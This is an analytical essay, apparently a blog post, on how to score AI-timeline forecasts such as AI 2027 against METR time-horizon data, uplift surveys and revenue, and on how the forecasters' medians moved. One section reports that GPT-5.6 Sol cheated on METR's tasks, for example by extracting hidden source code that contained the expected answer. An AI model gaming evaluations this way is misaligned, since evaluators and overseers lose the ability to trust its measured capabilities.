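The data favour the first setting of model A over the second by 15 to one, which calibrates the model. They also favour model A over model B by 0.16 to 0.04, or four to one, which confirms it. This doesn't count the data twice, because the average includes the settings that did badly. Updating the settings first and then comparing the models on the same data as if they were new would be a mistake, and would raise the odds from four to one to about 23 to one.

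The calculation is sound, but it requires a full list of settings, with weights that the data did not influence. If someone drops model A's second setting after seeing how badly it fit, the average rises to 0.30 and the odds to 7.5 to one. A forecaster who chooses parameters by hand after looking at the data can easily do the same without noticing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Steele and Werndl's view that predictivism fails for climate models with Mathias Frisch's view that climate modelling displays weak predictivism. If successful prediction is a sign of a well-built model, it should be especially useful evidence when outsiders can't easily tell how the modellers arrived at their settings.

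In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall argues that confirmation depends on whether a theory needed the data to fix one of its free parameters, not on which came first. A physicist can use the bright and dark bands produced by sodium light to calculate its wavelength and so make the wave theory more specific, but those bands support the more specific theory only if there is independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the theory, with the wavelength now fixed, correctly gives the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself. Similarly, METR's data, when used to set a doubling time, support a particular superexponential curve only for someone who already has reason to expect superexponential growth.

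### What counts as a prediction in a forecast revised every quarter

A match between a forecast and data counts as a prediction only if the forecasters wrote that version of the forecast without using the data. The April 2025 text still gives $55 billion as the leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2026, so that figure remains a prediction however often the forecasters have changed their minds since. METR's finding of faster progress inside Anthropic counts somewhat in favour of the April 2025 scenario, but not of the November 2026 update, which drew on that finding.

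A revision affects only the claims it changes. After the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, the fit between that estimate and a new uplift curve could no longer count as a success, because the curve was drawn from the lower starting point. The prediction of a $2.5 trillion valuation could still fail, just as before. The central run is a mixed case, since only its parameters date from April 2025.

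Barnes would also ask how strongly the forecasters believed the claim. He argues that a result raises their credibility most if they publicly gave the theory a high probability without relying on that result. *AI 2027* described AI speeding up research considerably by the end of 2026, but Kokotajlo later gave only about a 4% probability to the kind of acceleration METR found. The finding therefore supports the scenario more than it supports his later judgement.

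Frequent revision also means that each version may face too little new data before the next one replaces it. If the horizon doubles every four months, three months of progress is three quarters of a doubling, less than the standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who refits the curve every quarter could look right every time without ever passing a demanding test. If graders keep scoring old versions for a year or more, each has to predict about three doublings correctly, and the graders can also see whether the revisions improved the forecasts.

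Chemists also revised Mendeleyev's table when they discovered argon, for which it had no place. The column they added could have been an ad hoc fix to save the table, but it led them to predict further noble gases, including neon, which they soon found. A comparable success for the November update would be a measurement from 2027 that the update led readers to expect and the earlier versions did not.

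## When the measurements themselves are revised

Researchers sometimes revise the measurements used to check a forecast, which can change how accurate it looks even when AI systems have not changed. In August 2025, readers of a LessWrong thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, judged *AI 2027* by GPT-5's results. One called GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential growth, which a graph showed reaching four hours by the end of the year. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% for that month. Within seven months, the scenario's authors had found a bug in their published curve, METR had raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, and OpenAI had reported that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty.

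### How METR estimates a time horizon

For a task's length, METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which skilled people completed it, or usually a researcher's estimate if it has no such times. The S-shaped curve that it fits to an AI system's successes and failures is a logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

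p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates imply a slope, β, of just under 0.6. With a β of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 72 minutes. The forecasts in *AI 2027* use the 80% horizon, so their score depends on the slope of the curve as well as its midpoint.

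METR computes the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, but it leaves out errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection therefore matters more for a threshold such as "a month of human work" than for a growth rate.

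### The new task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the descriptions or human times of another 53. The 50% horizons of existing models changed as follows.

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
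| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new task suite mostly lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which makes progress look faster. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one. Over the 29 months between their releases, those ratios imply doubling times of 6.2 months and 4.9 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time for all models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

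METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. It also switched to different software for running the tests, and that switch would have lowered Opus 4.5's estimate on the old tasks from 289 minutes to 270. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity, but it considers the new suite better overall. The new estimates are consistent with what METR had published, since they generally fall within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's old estimate of 138 minutes, for example, had an interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The revision is still a problem for any analysis that treated the 138 minutes as exact.

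### The March 2026 correction

METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. On 3 March 2026, METR removed the penalty's effect, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

The penalty had also been lowering the 80% horizons, so these generally rose after the correction. *AI 2027* uses the 80% horizon, so recent models moved closer to its curve, although news that METR had cut its estimates would reasonably suggest the opposite. METR notes that the correction had a larger effect on the 80% horizons of earlier models, so measured growth since those models may be slightly slower.

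METR then tried other defensible ways of analysing the same data. The results changed most for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the strongest model at the time and so had the fewest failures to fit a curve to. Some of the 80% figures in this table are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
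| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes | About 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Standard, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out a few public AI research tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

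In another test, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though these results were strictly better than its real ones. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed the 50% line later. Counting those failures as successes made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

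Using one slope for all models gave the most accurate predictions for tasks that METR had held back from the fit. It also moves Opus 4.6 from below both curves that start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute time horizon to between them. But a shared slope would change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon too, so both curves would need a new starting point before this shift could count as evidence for the scenario.

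### The ceiling

To find a system's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a system solves most of the long tasks, its measured horizon depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to its results.

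METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The two models attempted many of the same tasks, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest, though this is not true of the size of the gap between them.

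The ceiling is even more restrictive for *AI 2027*. Its central run gives a value of about 120 hours for the end of 2026. That is at least four times as long as any task in the suite, so even a system that solved every task every time could not confirm it.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gives three estimates of its 50% horizon:

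| If METR treats cheating as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. At 89 days per doubling, that is over 13 months of progress, far more than any of METR's corrections to date. Each rule for scoring cheating attempts has a fault. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

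METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to assess a model's risks, but forecasters can't use that judgement to test the trend, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it. Similarly, a forecaster who picks 11.3 hours because it is close to the expected curve can't use that value to test the curve.

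### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since moved towards different kinds of tests. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks chosen to show how much the model might speed up AI research. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that are far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when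 a task calls for judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks should raise the ceiling on what can be measured, but they also change the measure again. A November value plotted alongside older values may show a jump that comes partly from the new tasks. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* timelines model, is one of the update's eleven contributors. There is no sign that this affected the results. Still, when a forecaster helps build the measure, it is useful to agree beforehand on how to score old forecasts with it.

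In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also bases a broader criticism on the contrast between tidy and untidy work. He compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds much shorter horizons on real work, and says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. This is important evidence about what the systems are worth to their users, but weaker evidence about the scenario's pace, because employees may give harder work to better models, which would hold down the success rate. The scenario's curve also starts from a METR measurement, so a fair comparison needs an early-2025 value from the same internal data.

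### Revised estimates of uplift

Researchers disagree far more about uplift than about time horizons. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down. METR then ran another study and found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. It suspects these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them a great deal were less willing to take part.

Suppose AI makes half of all programmers 1.4 times as fast and does nothing for the rest, so the true average speedup is 1.2. If only a fifth of the programmers AI helps volunteer for a study, but all the others do, the average speedup in the study will be about 1.07.

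Surveys of AI companies' staff probably err in the other direction. In Anthropic's internal surveys, the average reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. In informal Slack polls in October, employees thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

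| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial with early-2025 tools | Programmers' speed | Below 1 |
| METR's later study | Programmers' speed | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | Coding speed, by employees' own estimates | 4 |
| Anthropic polls, October 2026 | Working speed, by employees' own estimates | Up to 12 |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic, October 2026 | Pace of model improvement, compared with 2024–2025 | About 2 |

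These are different quantities from different dates, so they don't form a trend, although a careless or motivated reader could draw one from 1.04 to 12. Surveys are more useful for measuring growth than levels. If staff always overstate their gains by the same factor, their answers will still give the correct growth rate. But staff may well become more enthusiastic as the technology improves and overstate their gains by more, in which case the surveys would overstate growth too.

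The first METR trial changed the score of *AI 2027* even though AI itself had not changed. The trial led the authors to lower their estimate of early-2025 uplift. Under the new estimate, the world was already behind the scenario on this measure when they published it, and took about nine months to reach the level of uplift at the scenario's start.

A pace multiplier works badly for such a revision. If uplift has grown at the predicted rate from the lower start, the world will stay about nine months behind the scenario and reach its March 2027 level around December 2027. At February's score of 17% of the predicted pace, the world would not reach that level until mid-2036. The 17% figure is also easy to misstate. Lifland, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, described it as progress being "17% slower than we predicted", which would be a pace of 83%.

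Estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic also rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. The system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more in September, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's November report gave 1.9. Infobae attributes the last rise to METR's inclusion of unreleased models, so it reflects better data rather than two months of faster progress. METR also warns that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

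### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

One of *AI 2027*'s worst results in the first grading was on SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

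These figures imply that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a system that solved all 500 problems would score about 84%, just below the scenario's target of 85% for mid-2025. A faulty test may reject only some correct solutions, so higher scores are possible. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores without making them better at programming.

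The two faults affect the score in opposite directions, so nobody can say what the actual score of 74.5% should have been. The prediction still missed, because it specifically named this benchmark. But the miss is weaker evidence about AI's coding ability than it seemed in early February. The faulty tests would have been a better reason to drop the prediction from the August grading than its age was.

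### Rescoring a forecast fairly

After a measure is revised, a fair trajectory check uses the same version of it for both the forecast and the data. Suppose someone forecast, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, that the 50% horizon would double every 4.5 months. GPT-5 came out 5.4 months later. On the old suite, the horizon had risen from 56 to 138 minutes, which is 1.3 doublings, or about 1.09 times the forecast pace. On the new suite, it had risen from 60 to 214 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings, or about 1.53 times the forecast pace. Comparing GPT-5's new value with Claude's old one gives 1.61, which is wrong on either suite.

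The checker should report both 1.09 and 1.53. The second is probably based on better tasks, but the first is what readers would have calculated in August 2025, and the difference shows how much the score depends on which version of the measurements is used.

Each score also needs its error interval. On the new suite, GPT-5's 95% interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes. If we take Claude's 60 minutes as exact, the pace could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.5, so we can't tell from this one model whether actual progress was ahead of the forecast or behind it.

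The same step weakens the claim that AI research is running five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's full range for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 to 2.6. The high end is far above anything in the scenario for 2026, while the low end is about where the scenario was at the start of that year, which would put the world several months behind it.

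When a measure saturates, the checker should stop calculating a pace and treat the reading as a lower bound. Mythos Preview's horizon can still count against slow forecasts, since even the bottom of its interval is more than twice what METR's seven-month trend gives for that date. But the suite can't distinguish a horizon of 50 hours from one of 500, so we can't use it to determine which of the faster forecasts is right.

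## From a trajectory to a date, and from a date back to checkpoints

A forecaster who thinks the world is following a scenario at a steady pace can estimate when an event will happen by dividing the time the scenario allows for it by that pace. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence happens during 2027, which starts 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029.

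The AI Futures Project gave these dates in February 2026 but expected the takeoff to come somewhat later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because computing power and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly than they did in 2025. To estimate the effect, it set up its newer model so that the takeoff fell on the stretched dates if neither kind of growth slowed. Adding the slowdown then delayed the start by about half a year and the end by about a year. The model leaves out AI's contribution to hardware research, and including it would shorten the takeoff.

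### Stretching the story evenly

Dividing every interval by 0.65 assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow it equally during the takeoff. There is no strong reason to expect this, because most of the scenario's progress before 2027 comes from bigger data centres and human researchers, while most of its progress during the takeoff comes from AI systems doing research. A disappointing benchmark score in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how fast research will go once AI systems do nearly all of it.

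Other assumptions fit the February grading equally well. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the world was about three months behind by the end of 2025. If it then matched the scenario's speed, it would still be about three months behind in 2027. The first half of 2026 roughly fit this assumption, since progress between the two gradings ran at about the scenario's speed.

| Assumption | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
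|---|---|---|
| 65% of the scenario's speed in 2025, full speed afterwards | April 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| 65% until the takeoff begins, full speed afterwards | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% throughout | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 65%, with slower growth in computing power and labour | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The end of the takeoff varies by more than two years, although all four rows use the same pace for 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't rely on the even stretch for their own forecasts. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, later than any start date in the table, but he expected the takeoff to last only about a year. Lifland's median was in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years.

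Later work on the model shows how uncertain the length of the takeoff is. In August the AI Futures Project added a delay for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast with the group that month, suspected that the model was missing other similar delays. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore made the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts last at least six months. The model also ignores AI's effect on chip production, which he worried could make takeoffs too long, so he capped many of the longest ones at two, five or ten years.

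### Which milestone arrives in mid-2027

In August the AI Futures Project calculated that at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project defines an automated coder as an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario instead has a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months to that date become almost 31, which moves the arrival to late October 2027, later than the project's mid-2027 date.

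A footnote with the formula explains the difference. It starts from 2027.0, the first day of the year:

(2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 + 2025.25 = 2027.58

The result is the end of July 2027, which puts the automated coder about two months before the superhuman coder. This is reasonable, since the automated coder is the weaker milestone, but the authors chose its position after writing the story. At a pace of 60%, their formula gives early March 2028, while counting from March 2027 gives June.

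The forecasters don't seem to have used the same starting point throughout. In April 2026 they converted a pace of 65% into an automated coder in 2028. Counting from March 2027 gives March 2028, which fits, but counting from the start of 2027 gives December 2027. They may have rounded. But the choice of starting point shifts the date by two or three months, and Kokotajlo changed his forecast by only one month based on this method.

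The range of paces affects the date more than the choice of milestone does. At a 70% pace, the August formula gives October 2027, and at 90% it gives March 2027, when the superhuman coder appears in the scenario.

### How the authors' medians moved

The authors' medians moved considerably later and then earlier between April 2025 and August 2026. The AI Futures Project has published a history of both authors' AGI forecasts up to January 2026. The April 2026 AGI values are approximate because they come from subtracting the reported change of about a year and a half from the January values.

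| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030. AGI: 2031 | Kokotajlo: the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. Lifland: early results from the timelines models |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029. AGI: December 2030 | Automated coder: early 2032. AGI: January 2035 | A new model with less speed-up before full automation, and slightly slow progress |
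| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028. AGI: about mid-2029 | Automated coder: mid-2030. AGI: about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons and impressive coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: October 2027, by the uplift method alone. AGI: November 2028 | Slightly earlier than in April | Two new methods that roughly agreed with the old one |

Kokotajlo's August figures come from a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's charts in a comment on its update. The range around the October 2027 median is wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

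Because the milestone changed, comparing the dates alone understates how much Lifland's forecast moved. His median was 2030 for a superhuman coder in April 2025 and mid-2030 for an automated coder a year later. The automated coder is easier to build, so he had come to expect somewhat slower progress overall.

Forecast dates moved later during 2025 mostly because the timelines models changed. Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033 in July, after the corrections to the timelines model and the METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo cited "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general", according to FutureSearch. FutureSearch had given the latest dates of all the forecasters in April 2025, and it noted in January 2026 that the others had moved closer to its own.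 Three months later, the others had started moving back toward earlier dates.

In the spring, Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded from METR's new task suite and several new models that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

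A simple calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes matters. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate. Reaching three work years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one work year reduces the 50 months to 44. The faster growth therefore brings the date forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by another six. Those six months come from a judgement about what an automated coder needs, not from a change in measured progress. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes faster growth later on.

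These shifts are small compared with earlier ones. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. But the recent shifts are large relative to the time remaining. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025, nearly five in January 2026, and just over two in August 2026.

The difference between two medians is also a poor estimate of the time between two milestones. Suppose each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for the first step is one year. Both steps are quick 36% of the time, so the median for completing both is 11 years. Subtracting the medians gives ten years for the second step, but its median is one year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a real example in *AIs can now often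 do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His medians for two AI milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but if AI reaches the first before 2035, he expects the second to follow in about 1.75 years.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model relied on time horizons to set how capable an automated coder has to be. The project considers this a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon is. The August update therefore added two other methods, based on coding uplift and on revenue.

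The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, so that a system that gives no speed-up counts as zero. In its simplest version, this quantity doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

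log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Both of the first two estimates are uncertain, and other plausible values make the date up to a year earlier or about two years later:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
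| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's later study, and the 4 is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. To correct for this, the forecasters estimated when a model on that trend would have reached the same level and spread the growth over that longer period. The surveys also differ in what they report, since the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth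 was slower.

The full model requires more uplift, about 32 in the median case, but Kokotajlo's version still gives an earlier date, October 2027. It lets the doublings get shorter as AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks, and it includes AI's effect on the speed of research.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's update objected that uplift measures how much AI helps human coders, while an automated coder has to work without them. A tool that multiplies a programmer's output by 30 might still produce nothing without the programmer. Someone replied that AI takes over the work gradually, so rising uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. The commenter then pointed out that managers might start giving work directly to AI well before uplift reaches 32, or that expert coders' uplift might pass 32 before any manager could do without them. This is a good objection to treating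 20 or 32 as a precise threshold, though it doesn't show that the estimates are too early or too late.

Revenue is easier to measure, at least when companies publish it. According to the project, the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly a year of progress. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. They expect growth to slow, so they use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. Readers objected that wider adoption and generous financing could raise revenue without any gain in capabilities, and that competition could keep revenue low even as capabilities rose. The forecasters acknowledge similar problems, and Kokotajlo gives uplift nearly half of the total weight.

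### Three methods and one model

Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him slightly more confident. The methods use different measurements, but each estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The same model then calculates when the leading company will have that much. If its forecast of computing power is too high, all three dates will be too early. Halstead noted that the forecasters hadn't updated these inputs since December and that he now expected more investment in AI than he had then.

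The measurements are also related, because a strong new model tends to raise time horizons, the company's sales and the speed-up that staff report at the same time. The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods, already knowing roughly what date they expected.

If three estimates each have a standard deviation of 18 months and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a standard deviation of about 17 months, hardly better than a single estimate. Agreement between estimates with such correlated errors is weak evidence that any of them is right.

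In these comparisons, the predicted date varied much more between forecasters than between methods, which helps show where the uncertainty lies. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder were two years apart, although both forecasters used the same model and had access to the same data. In August, three methods with Kokotajlo's parameters gave nearly the same date.

Kokotajlo treated the pace of *AI 2027* as a fourth source of evidence and again noted that the methods agreed. But that pace already includes uplift and revenue, and he is the scenario's lead author. He adjusted his forecast only slightly for it, so little of the forecast depends on the four methods being independent.

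The other two forecasters adjusted the model's results. Lifland expects an automated coder somewhat later than those results suggest, partly because the model may contain unknown mistakes and partly because companies may run short of suitable training data. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was also later than his models' medians, and he now thinks the later date looks closer to the truth. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

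### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. The project had previously implied that its dates allowed for such delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had assumed there would be none. The older medians therefore don't all rest on the same assumption about delays, and part of any difference between them and the August medians may come from the new condition.

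The condition soon mattered for scoring. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September it stopped training its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

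If an automated coder arrives by the forecast date despite such pauses, the forecast has done at least as well as it would have without them. If the date passes without one, the forecasters can say that the condition was not met, so a failure may not count against the forecast even though a success counts in full. To prevent this, someone has to estimate how long each pause delayed the automated coder. Suppose the forecast date is January 2028 and an automated coder arrives in June. If pauses delayed it by six months, the forecast was right about what was technically feasible. If they delayed it by only two weeks, the forecast was more than four months too early.

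Estimating that delay is difficult because researchers can keep designing experiments while a large training run is on hold, and a rival that hasn't paused may take the lead. There is also no clear line between ordinary caution and a departure from the fastest feasible course. A company that tests a model for an extra month is going slower than it could, but forecasters would normally expect some testing. The fairest approach is to record each pause when it happens, with an estimate of the delay it causes, before anyone knows whether forecasters will need it to excuse a missed date.

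The condition makes sense for a forecaster who wants to show governments how much time they would have if they did nothing. It doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which describes what companies and governments do as well as what is feasible. A trajectory check of the scenario should therefore count a slowdown caused by a pause the same way as any other slowdown.

### Working back from early 2027

Forecasters can also start from a date and ask what would have to happen first. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Greenblatt set out to make this prediction testable before the predicted date in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late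 2025.

He first had to decide what Anthropic's prediction meant. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work at any given company and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be false. Anthropic's wording varied between "we expect" and "could emerge as soon as", so he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%, compared with his own 6%.

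Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure, because AI can write most of a company's code without making its engineers much more productive.

Greenblatt therefore derived checkpoints from *AI 2027*. He judged that powerful AI appears in the scenario around September 2027, and that by October 2025 the real world had reached about June 2025 in the scenario. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each interval had to shrink to about 60% of its length, and progress would have to run at 1.6 times the scenario's speed. He estimated that the world had so far covered only two months of the scenario in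 six, about half the pace that the AI Futures Project found for 2025.

The checkpoints refer to ordinary engineering tasks inside an AI company. Greenblatt guessed that AI systems' horizons on such tasks were half as long as on METR's tasks, so the last column doubles the task length, with a working day counted as eight hours.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks AI completes more often than not | Equivalent METR 50% horizon |
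|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | An hour and a half | 3 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months | 1,000 hours or more |
| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | | |

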